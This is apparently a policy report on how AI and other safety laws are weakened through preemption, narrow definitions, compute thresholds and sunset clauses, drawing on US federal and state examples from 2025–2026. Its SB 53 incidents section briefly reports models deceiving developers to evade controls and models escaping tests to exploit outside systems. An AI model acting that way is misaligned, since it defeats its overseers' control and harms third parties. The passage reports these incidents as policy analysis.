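Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of duties. All developers of models above a set amount of training computation must publish safety information about each new model and report serious incidents. "Large" developers must also follow a published safety plan and undergo an annual audit. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organisation.

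*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) no longer blocks all state laws on AI development. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate people and companies that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws.

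This persuaded one critic of the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed that draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the new bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* (2026). The same release describes the new bill's clause as covering only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses.

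That description is too generous, because in two places the ban on state rules is broader than the federal duty. The federal duty to hire a verification organisation applies only to very large developers, but the clause bars states from requiring verification of any developer's work on catastrophic risks. Federal law would not require verification for a company with revenue of $4 billion, and states could not. The federal duty to report incidents covers only frontier models, while the ban on state reporting rules covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", with no size limit.

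The June draft would have blocked many state laws for three years. The July bill would block fewer, but its new clause has no expiry date.

The meaning of "new" is also uncertain because the bill does not define it. A court could read it as leaving in place duties that states had imposed before the Act passed, or as barring any duty beyond the federal ones. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which suggests the second reading.

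In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and secondarily to the Science Committee. The second referral had no visible effect, since the Energy and Commerce chair stopped the bill in September. The queue for the floor was also long. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the floor.

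### Ceilings and floors in the autumn of 2026

John Thune and Cruz were working on a Senate bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators wanted this bill to preempt state AI laws too, and to include a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking for a strong federal floor and warning against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The talks stalled later that month.

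In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would have preempted much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that do AI research. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

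After the November election, the leading House proposals moved towards federal minimum standards that states could exceed. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force. She announced in a press release, reprinted by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

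| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal safety rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget clause, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years (later five) | None | Struck out 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing any AI model, for three years | Duties for large frontier developers | Frontier part became the FRONTIER Act |
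| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three subjects, with no time limit | Three tiers of duties | Stuck in committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Stricter laws survive | Revised version of the July duties | Summary only |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Stricter laws survive | Frameworks, reports, emergency powers | Outline only |

Dropping preemption could make a federal law harder to pass. Companies and many Republicans have been willing to discuss strict duties partly because they would get uniform rules in return, as the chemical industry did in 2016. Without preemption, the new bills may not get 60 votes in the Senate or a president's signature. If they fail, state laws remain in force, which is better for California than for a state with no AI safety law. The difference may be small for frontier models, however, because developers that follow California's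 rules are unlikely to build a less safe version for other states.

### States that override their own cities

Some states that want to keep their own AI laws have also restricted the AI rules their cities can pass. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This removes little protection, because few cities would attempt such a rule and the state imposes its own duties on developers.

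The Texas AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but a Texas city could not do the same. The state law bans some intentional misuse of AI, including systems designed to discriminate unlawfully, but it does not require private employers to audit their tools. On hiring, the Texas clause therefore resembles the tobacco laws that barred local action without replacing it with an equivalent rule.

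### How far the tobacco pattern repeats

In both the tobacco and AI campaigns, supporters of preemption attached it to bills that legislators could hardly refuse. States needed a youth tobacco law to protect their addiction treatment grants, and Republicans in Congress needed a tax bill. The 2025 moratorium offered less than most tobacco preemption laws, which usually included at least a mild rule on smoking or sales. The June 2026 draft used a later tobacco tactic, adding a preemption clause to a genuine safety bill.

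Tobacco executives hid their plans, while Trump, Cruz and Guthrie said openly that they wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic's draft, which became public only through a leak, shows that the company wanted to displace state frontier laws. The draft also contains federal duties, so it does not show a plan to leave AI unregulated. No internal AI company papers comparable to the tobacco archive have surfaced, so the public record does not establish what the companies hoped to gain from the 2025 moratorium.

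Opponents were also better placed than in the tobacco fights, when cigarette companies used state legislatures against city councils that had little influence in the state capitol. Congress was trying to override governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who have staff, press offices and party ties to its members. Republican governors could tell Republican senators that the clause took power from their own states.

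The proposal at first drew so little attention that Greene missed it. Forty attorneys general came to oppose it, and 99 senators voted to remove it after opponents found it and forced a separate vote. The defence bill offered no such vote, so opponents depended on press reports to learn about the plan in time.

Much of the FRONTIER Act's effect on state law also comes from outside its preemption section. A clause in its verification part would make licensed verification organisations "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove in federal court to a high standard. Some protection may be necessary, because few auditors would accept work that could bankrupt them after one disaster. But the clause would take away victims'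 rights under state law, and Trahan's section-by-section summary of the July bill does not mention it.

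## Definitions and thresholds that shrink a law's scope

A legislator can leave a bill's duties and penalties alone and still remove most of its effect by changing whom or what they apply to. Drafters set a law's scope in four places, shown here with simplified wording:

| What the text settles | Broad wording | Narrow wording | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Any company that trains a frontier model" | "Any such company with revenue above $500 million" | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
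| Which product is covered | "Any product containing nicotine" | "Any product made from tobacco" | Makers of synthetic nicotine |
| Which conduct triggers a duty | "Uses software to screen applicants" | "Uses software in place of human judgement" | Employers who keep a person in the process |
| Which exemptions apply | "Except data that federal banking law protects" | "Except banks" | Banks, for all their other data |

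These edits attract little notice because the bill keeps its title and list of duties, and members who vote for the narrowed version can still truthfully say they voted for a privacy law. Seeing what an edit removes often takes specialist knowledge, such as how many fluorine atoms a chemical contains. After the law takes effect, companies outside its scope file no reports, so officials have no record of the edit's effects.

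### Small changes in privacy, chemicals and tobacco law

California's 2018 privacy law let people tell a business to stop selling their data. It defined a sale as passing data to another company "for monetary or other valuable consideration", which includes trading data for a service. Much online advertising works this way. A shop puts an advertising company's tracking code on its website and gets audience measurements or better-targeted advertisements in return. A 2019 bill, SB 753, would have excluded much of this tracking from the definition, but it did not pass. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claim that such trades were sales.

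Virginia's 2021 privacy law counts an exchange of personal data as a sale only if the company receives money. Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted the bill, which is good evidence that the wording came from Amazon. The narrow definition harms Virginians less than it might seem, because the law gives them a separate right to refuse targeted advertising. California voters addressed this gap in 2020 by adding a right to stop companies from "sharing" data for targeted advertising, whether or not the companies receive anything in return.

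Virginia's privacy law exempts every financial institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, whereas California's exempts only the data that the Act protects. The federal definition of "financial institution" includes payday lenders and mortgage brokers. If a lender tracks website visitors who never become customers, the federal Act does not protect that data. California's law can still apply to it, but Virginia's cannot because the lender itself is exempt. Connecticut started with an exemption like Virginia's, but in 2025 it switched to exempting the data, along with a shorter list of institutions such as banks and insurers.

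**PFAS** are fluorine-based chemicals known as "forever chemicals" because they barely break down. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition that covers nearly any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. Researchers applied it to PubChem, a public chemical database, and found about 7 million substances that met it. For a 2023 reporting rule, the EPA used a narrower definition that in most cases requires two neighbouring fluorinated carbons. It expected the rule to cover at least 1,462 substances.

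Those two counts exaggerate the difference because PubChem lists many compounds that nobody sells, while the EPA counted only substances that companies had made or used in the United States since 2011. Trifluoroacetic acid, which accumulates in water, gives a fairer comparison. It has one fully fluorinated carbon, so it is a PFAS under the OECD definition but not under the EPA's. More than twenty states use the one-carbon test, but Delaware's 2021 drinking-water law requires at least two such carbons and excludes gases and volatile liquids.

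A broad definition also has drawbacks. The OECD's definition covers the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac), so a ban that used it would need an exemption for medicines. The OECD cautions that the term describes a chemical structure and does not show that a substance is harmful.

The 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco applied to products "made or derived from tobacco". In July 2020 the agency told the e-cigarette brand Puff Bar to take its flavoured products off the market. Puff Bar returned in early 2021 with nicotine made in a laboratory, which the definition did not cover, and that year it was the most popular e-cigarette brand among American school pupils who vaped. In March 2022 Congress used a government spending bill to extend the definition to "nicotine from any source".

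Some manufacturers then moved to 6-methyl nicotine, a close chemical relative. The 2009 law defines nicotine by its chemical name, so the new wording may not cover the substitute. There is no sign that anyone wrote the original definition to exempt synthetic nicotine, which was not a significant product in 2009. Companies found the gap later and designed products to take advantage of it.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

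Local Law 144, which New York City enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-measured case. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

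The definition of a covered tool changed several times:

- The original 2020 bill covered tools that automatically filter candidates in a way that "establishes a preferred candidate".
- The 2021 law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.
- The city's first draft rules, in 2022, interpreted this to include using a tool's output to "overrule or modify" a conclusion that people had reached.
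- The final rules of 2023 dropped "or modify". They cover an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Under the final rules, an employer that weights the software's score at 30 per cent, and the interview and references at 35 per cent each, does not need an audit. The employer chooses those weights, and outsiders cannot see them. Alexandra Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The New York Times in 2023 that a potentially landmark law had been "watered down". Colorado also changed the wording that triggers its requirements when it replaced its 2024 AI law.

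For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent). The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, since an employer might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. They called this "null compliance" because an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer owed one.

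Suppose that 60 per cent of the 391 employers, about 235, used some kind of automated screening. The 18 that posted audits would then be about 8 per cent of users. The definition could have covered only those 18, all of which complied, or it could have covered every user, with 92 per cent ignoring the law. The study cannot show which is closer to the truth.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city helpline never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

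Both reviews applied the same definition, so the gap between one case and 17 comes from how carefully the reviewers looked. Weak enforcement therefore explains some of the missing audits. But the auditors could only call the cases *potential* violations, probably in part because proving a violation under that definition may require knowing how much weight an employer gave a score. If the law instead applied to any employer that scores applicants with software, the city could check compliance against a software vendor's customer list.

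The definition may also distort the audits that employers do publish, because an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law had never applied to it. Nearly all of the published audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The rules also let employers leave out certain historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). When Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits, they ran into problems with demographic coverage and the reliability of the data, among other problems (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

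### How AI laws use computing power and revenue

Laws on the most advanced AI models usually apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications), a limit called a *compute threshold*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the reasoning. Training with more computation has made models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can also estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

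California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also counts operations used in any later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller developers of such models must publish a basic report on each one, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

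New York's RAISE Act had a different scope when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The New York State Senate's text covered two kinds of model:

- a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing
- a model made by *distillation* from one of those, if its computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one.

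Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, a deal New York calls a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model. The final version dropped the cost test and the distillation rule. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the amendments introduced the $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties.

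The amendments mainly narrowed the law by removing distilled models from its scope and reducing the duties of start-ups that spend heavily but earn little, though they also extended it to 10^26 models that cost less than $100 million. Public debate over the bill had mostly ended by then, so the changes drew less scrutiny than they would have in June. But the governor and legislators announced the deal, and matching California's law was a reasonable aim.

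The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, whatever the company's revenue. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can extend the classification to a model trained with less computation if its capabilities are comparable.

### Most 2026 Claude models fall below California's line

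On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that bear on these choices. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an Anthropic employee's clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. A commenter there guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

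SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if at least one of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. But the law's requirements for a framework, risk summaries and incident reports, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, cover only "frontier models", so they do not apply to a smaller Claude model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its new models anyway, so the immediate effect is that the state could not act under SB 53 if the company stopped doing so for smaller models.

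Developers also have to decide which computation to count. Suppose a company trains a model with 4×10^25 operations, then releases two updates that each add another 4×10^25. The last release has used 1.2×10^26 in total. SB 53 appears to cover it, even though no single stage came close to the threshold, because the law adds later modifications to the original training run. It's not clear whether Anthropic's figures include the computation used for earlier versions. If they don't, a count based on them may leave out Claude models that the law covers.

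A distilled model is harder to cover because the company trains it separately, and SB 53 does not mention the computation that went into the larger model whose outputs it learned from. The table applies each law to four hypothetical models, assuming that each training run of 3×10^26 operations cost more than $100 million and that the distilled model cost $20 million.

| Hypothetical model | California, and New York as amended | New York as first passed | EU AI Act |
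|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26 operations, company with $10 billion in revenue | All duties | All duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| 6×10^25 operations, same company | None | None | Presumed systemic risk |
| 3×10^26 operations, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Lighter duties | All duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| Distilled from the large company's 3×10^26 model with 2×10^25 operations | None | All duties | Presumed systemic risk |

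Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases probably resemble the 6×10^25 model, although any that used less than 10^25 operations would also fall below the EU's threshold. The original New York law would not have covered them either, unless Anthropic distilled them from a larger model.

The 2026 federal drafts differ on the same points. The June draft's $500 million revenue test would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold were 10^26, most 2026 Claude models would fall outside all three tiers of its duties.

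Anthropic's leaked draft bill used the EU's threshold, which made it broader on this point than California's law. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic probably knew by then that a 10^26 threshold would miss most of its recent models.

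A fixed compute threshold also covers less each year as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 3×10^26 operations to train today and that the amount needed falls to a third each year. After one year it takes 10^26, which is California's threshold, and after three years about 1.1×10^25, just above the EU's. Opponents can therefore shrink the law's scope without amending it, by blocking updates to the threshold.

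### Incidents that SB 53 does not count

SB 53 also limits which events a developer must report. Stolen model weights and loss of control over a model count as *critical safety incidents* only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model deceiving its developer counts if the model does so to get around the developer's controls and clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

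An AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may therefore not qualify. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for stronger rules, including wider incident reporting. The recommendations followed dozens of cases in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

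Legislators had no obvious reason to foresee this kind of incident when they wrote the definition in 2025. They had also widened another part of the law as the bill progressed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft set the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people, and the final law lowered it to 50. Anthropic's draft federal bill would use California's final figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide when the government could block a model, a much more serious step, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

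### Why a legislature might choose a narrow scope

Small companies have fewer lawyers, and the same paperwork costs them a larger share of their budget. In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, applies this argument to the original distillation rule. A start-up with $30 million in capital that spent $5 million on distillation would have needed written plans for preventing events that kill or seriously injure 100 people. That requirement is a heavy burden if the start-up's model is weak, but sensible if distillation has preserved most of the larger model's dangerous abilities.

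Narrow wording can also make it easier for businesses to know whether a law applies to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Thousands of businesses can therefore ignore it without asking a lawyer. Compute thresholds help in the same way, since a developer can apply one while planning a training run.

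Opponents can attack a threshold for covering too little as well as too much. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that its focus on large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. He probably signed it because it required much less of developers, not because its definition was better.

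### Keeping a definition from going out of date

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can apply a definition before training starts, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can only recommend changes, so changing the threshold takes a new bill, which must pass the same committees as any other. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This is faster, but it also lets a Commission under industry pressure raise the threshold. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting an agency widen the scope on its own and requiring a vote to narrow it.

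**Relative thresholds.** Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but developers could not be sure in advance whether they were covered, because a rival's larger run would raise the threshold. The rule would still miss a small model that is unusually capable for its size.

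**Capability triggers.** A law could also cover any model that passes a test of dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. This addresses the danger directly, but the developer learns whether the law applies only after training, and companies may dispute which test to use. One possible measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use it to set common limits on AI progress. Kaplan considers it a valuable research tool but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so as a legal trigger it could miss a model that became dangerous at that stage. Using compute and capability as alternative triggers, as the EU does, leaves fewer gaps than using either alone.

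**Duties that follow the company.** California could keep the 10^26 and $500 million tests to identify large developers, then apply their duties to all their general-purpose models. This would require replacing "frontier models" with "foundation models" in a few places in SB 53, and would bring in Anthropic's smaller models without adding any small companies. The law would still miss a company whose models were all below the compute threshold. The state's November recommendations go further and propose baseline standards for all AI companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years (Ziosi, 2026).

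The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. New York could restore its distillation rule with a cost threshold above $5 million, which would address much of the complaint about start-ups.

New York City could require employers that use hiring software but consider themselves outside Local Law 144 to file a short statement of their reasons. AI developers close to a compute threshold could likewise file their compute figures. Regulators would then know who claimed to be outside the law and could check those claims.

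## Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them, so inaction favors their supporters. A sunset clause makes inaction favor the opponents, who can end the law by blocking its renewal at one veto point instead of proposing a repeal. They also know years in advance when the chance will come.

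In 2019 California banned facial recognition in police body cameras. The bill began as a permanent ban, but amendments cut it to three years. A 2022 bill to make the ban permanent did not become law, so the ban expired on 1 January 2023 without a vote to repeal it.

The effect of a sunset depends on what expires:

| What expires | Example | Who benefits if nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole programme | US security rules for chemical plants, 2023 | Plants that dislike the rules |
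| One power | The FBI's Patriot Act power to demand business records, 2020 | People whose records the FBI wanted |
| An agency's funding | The EPA's power to charge fees under the chemicals law | Companies that want less scrutiny |
| A concession to industry | Legal protection for companies that share data on cyberattacks | People who might sue those companies |

### How a deadline changes the bargaining

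*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that returns when the temporary one ends, not on the temporary law itself.

Suppose legislators rate laws from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), and each prefers the option closest to their ideal. A safety law stands at 6, and a committee chair who can block any bill has an ideal of 2. If the law is permanent, the chair cannot weaken it alone. If it is about to expire under a sunset clause, the chair can block its renewal, which would return the rules to 0. The chair prefers 0, which is two points from the ideal, to 6, which is four points away, but would accept a renewal below 4. Supporters therefore have to weaken the law or lose it, however well it has worked. A chair whose ideal is 3.5 would let the law be renewed unchanged,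 because 6 is closer to 3.5 than 0 is.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) is the best-known defence of expiring laws. When legislators know little about a new risk, a temporary law lets them act at once and decide again with better evidence. The deadline also gives them leverage over the agency that carries out the law, because the agency has to show results to survive.

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) disputes that expiring laws tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. Kysar's earlier work on temporary tax breaks argues that each renewal gives lobbyists another opening and legislators another chance to collect support from groups that need the renewal. Renewing a safety law creates the same opportunities, but its beneficiaries are usually less organised than the companies it regulates.

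### What happened when states adopted sunsets

Many US states put expiry dates in single statutes and also have general sunset laws that make agencies justify their existence on a schedule. Colorado passed the first in 1976. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* describes the Texas process, in which an agency evaluates itself, staff of a sunset commission analyse its costs and performance, and the commission holds hearings and makes recommendations. The agency closes unless the legislature acts to keep it.

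Most agencies survive sunset review. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews from eleven states, which ended 104 boards or laws (21 per cent). Ohio, which reviews many minor committees, accounts for 79 of those, and the rate in the other ten states was 11 per cent. A safety programme with an 11 per cent risk of ending at each review would have about a 56 per cent chance of surviving five reviews (0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56). This is only a rough guide, since the sample consists largely of boards, some of which had outlived their purpose.

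*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states published by the market-oriented Mercatus Center, found that sunset provisions reduced state regulation more than any other kind of review. It found only limited evidence that review by a legislative body or an independent agency reduced new rules. This suggests that the threat of expiry reduces regulation more than the review itself does. But the study measured the amount of regulation, which falls whether a state drops a useless licence or a useful safety rule.

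The most ambitious economic study is by Jones and Quandt (2025), who used state data from 1963 to 2022 to compare changes in states that adopted sunsets with changes in states that had not yet done so. They also compared individual states with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the change. On average, adoption was associated with a 27 per cent rise in real GDP per person within ten years, and the gains tapered off after about five. *New Research*, a summary from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, highlights Tennessee, where new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The state gained about $3,000 per person relative to its synthetic control.

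The 27 per cent gain is too large to take at face value. It amounts to about 2.4 per cent of extra growth a year for a decade, more than the country's usual growth rate. Several early adopters, including Texas, Louisiana and Alaska, were oil producers that boomed in the late 1970s, so energy prices may explain part of the gain. Jones and Quandt themselves found a much smaller effect when they excluded states without a good match. Their data also cannot show whether safety laws survived, or whether people were worse off where those laws lapsed.

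Governments can also add expiry dates to existing rules. An April 2025 executive order directed US energy regulators to do this and allowed extensions of up to five years at a time. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sent its latest rule on the subject to the White House for review in November.

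### A chemical security programme that ended after a 409–1 vote to keep it

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, required plants holding dangerous chemicals to meet security standards, accept inspections and check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. According to GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, the programme classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk in 2023.

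The US chemical plant security programme's authority was due to end on 27 July 2023. The House passed a two-year renewal by 409–1 on 25 July. The next day Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, asked for unanimous consent to take it up, and Rand Paul objected, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2023). ICIS's *Senator's opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023) reported that Paul said he would support renewal if the Senate added an amendment requiring a "duplication score" for every new proposal. With a day left and the summer recess about to start, leaders had no time to overcome his objection through cloture.

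Paul gave his reasons on the Senate floor, so it was publicly known who had stopped the bill. Industry had not asked for the lapse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, urged senators that September to restore the programme. The other senators never voted on the bill, and the programme ended.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the chemical security program, had made 14,105 inspections by July 2023. CISA's *2024 Chemical Security Seminars* (2024) reports that the agency made none in the following year and that about 100,000 names went unchecked. If plants had kept submitting names at the earlier rate of 9,000 a month, the number unchecked would now be around 360,000.

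The programme has not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security* reported in September 2026 that plants still cannot check staff against the watchlist, because only the government can. The agency's chemical-sector staff also fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. There is no public evidence that the lapse has led to an attack, and nobody can say how many attacks the programme had prevented.

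The date also mattered. Chemical Facility Security News noted that an earlier proposed expiry date for the renewal would have let Congress extend the programme again through a government funding bill. A House committee changed the date to 27 July 2025, when no such bill would normally be moving. A programme that expires on 30 September, the end of the federal budget year, has a better chance of being extended because Congress usually has to pass a funding bill then to keep the government open.

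### Chemicals fees and the price of renewal

The 2016 chemicals law let the EPA charge companies for reviewing their products, but only for ten years. Chris Jahn, head of the American Chemistry Council, told SmartBrief for *TSCA at 10* that the fees support about a quarter of the programme. Without the fees, the EPA would have to rely on annual appropriations, as it did before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

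The law's limits on state chemical rules, the industry's main gain from the 2016 bargain, have no expiry date. Congress made the agency's funding temporary, so only the funding came up for renegotiation.

Manufacturers wanted the fees to continue, because slow reviews keep new chemicals off the market, but they also wanted changes to the law in return. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* calls the expiry an "important opportunity" to consider such changes. More than 100 industry groups sent Congress their recommendations a year before the deadline, according to Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025). The National Association of Manufacturers (2026) asked lawmakers to "pair fee reauthorization with targeted reforms". It also objected to the law's citizen petitions, which it said let courts push the EPA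 into writing rules without the proper scientific analysis.

These documents show that the groups planned to use the deadline to change the law. The groups published the plan themselves, though, and some of the changes could be good policy, since a chemical stuck in review may be safer than the one it would replace.

A Senate draft in February 2026 would have extended the EPA's authority to collect fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) by 20 years and reworked the review of new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* reports that several Senate Democrats were willing to renew the fees, but some environmental groups opposed the industry's wider list of changes. With the midterm elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments. The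 stopgap funding law signed on 2 September extended the fees only to 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The industry has not won its changes, but it can push for them again at every deadline until Congress passes a longer renewal.

### Three extensions of the cybersecurity law in under a year

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks with each other or the government. Here the expiring provision benefits industry, so companies have to ask for its renewal.

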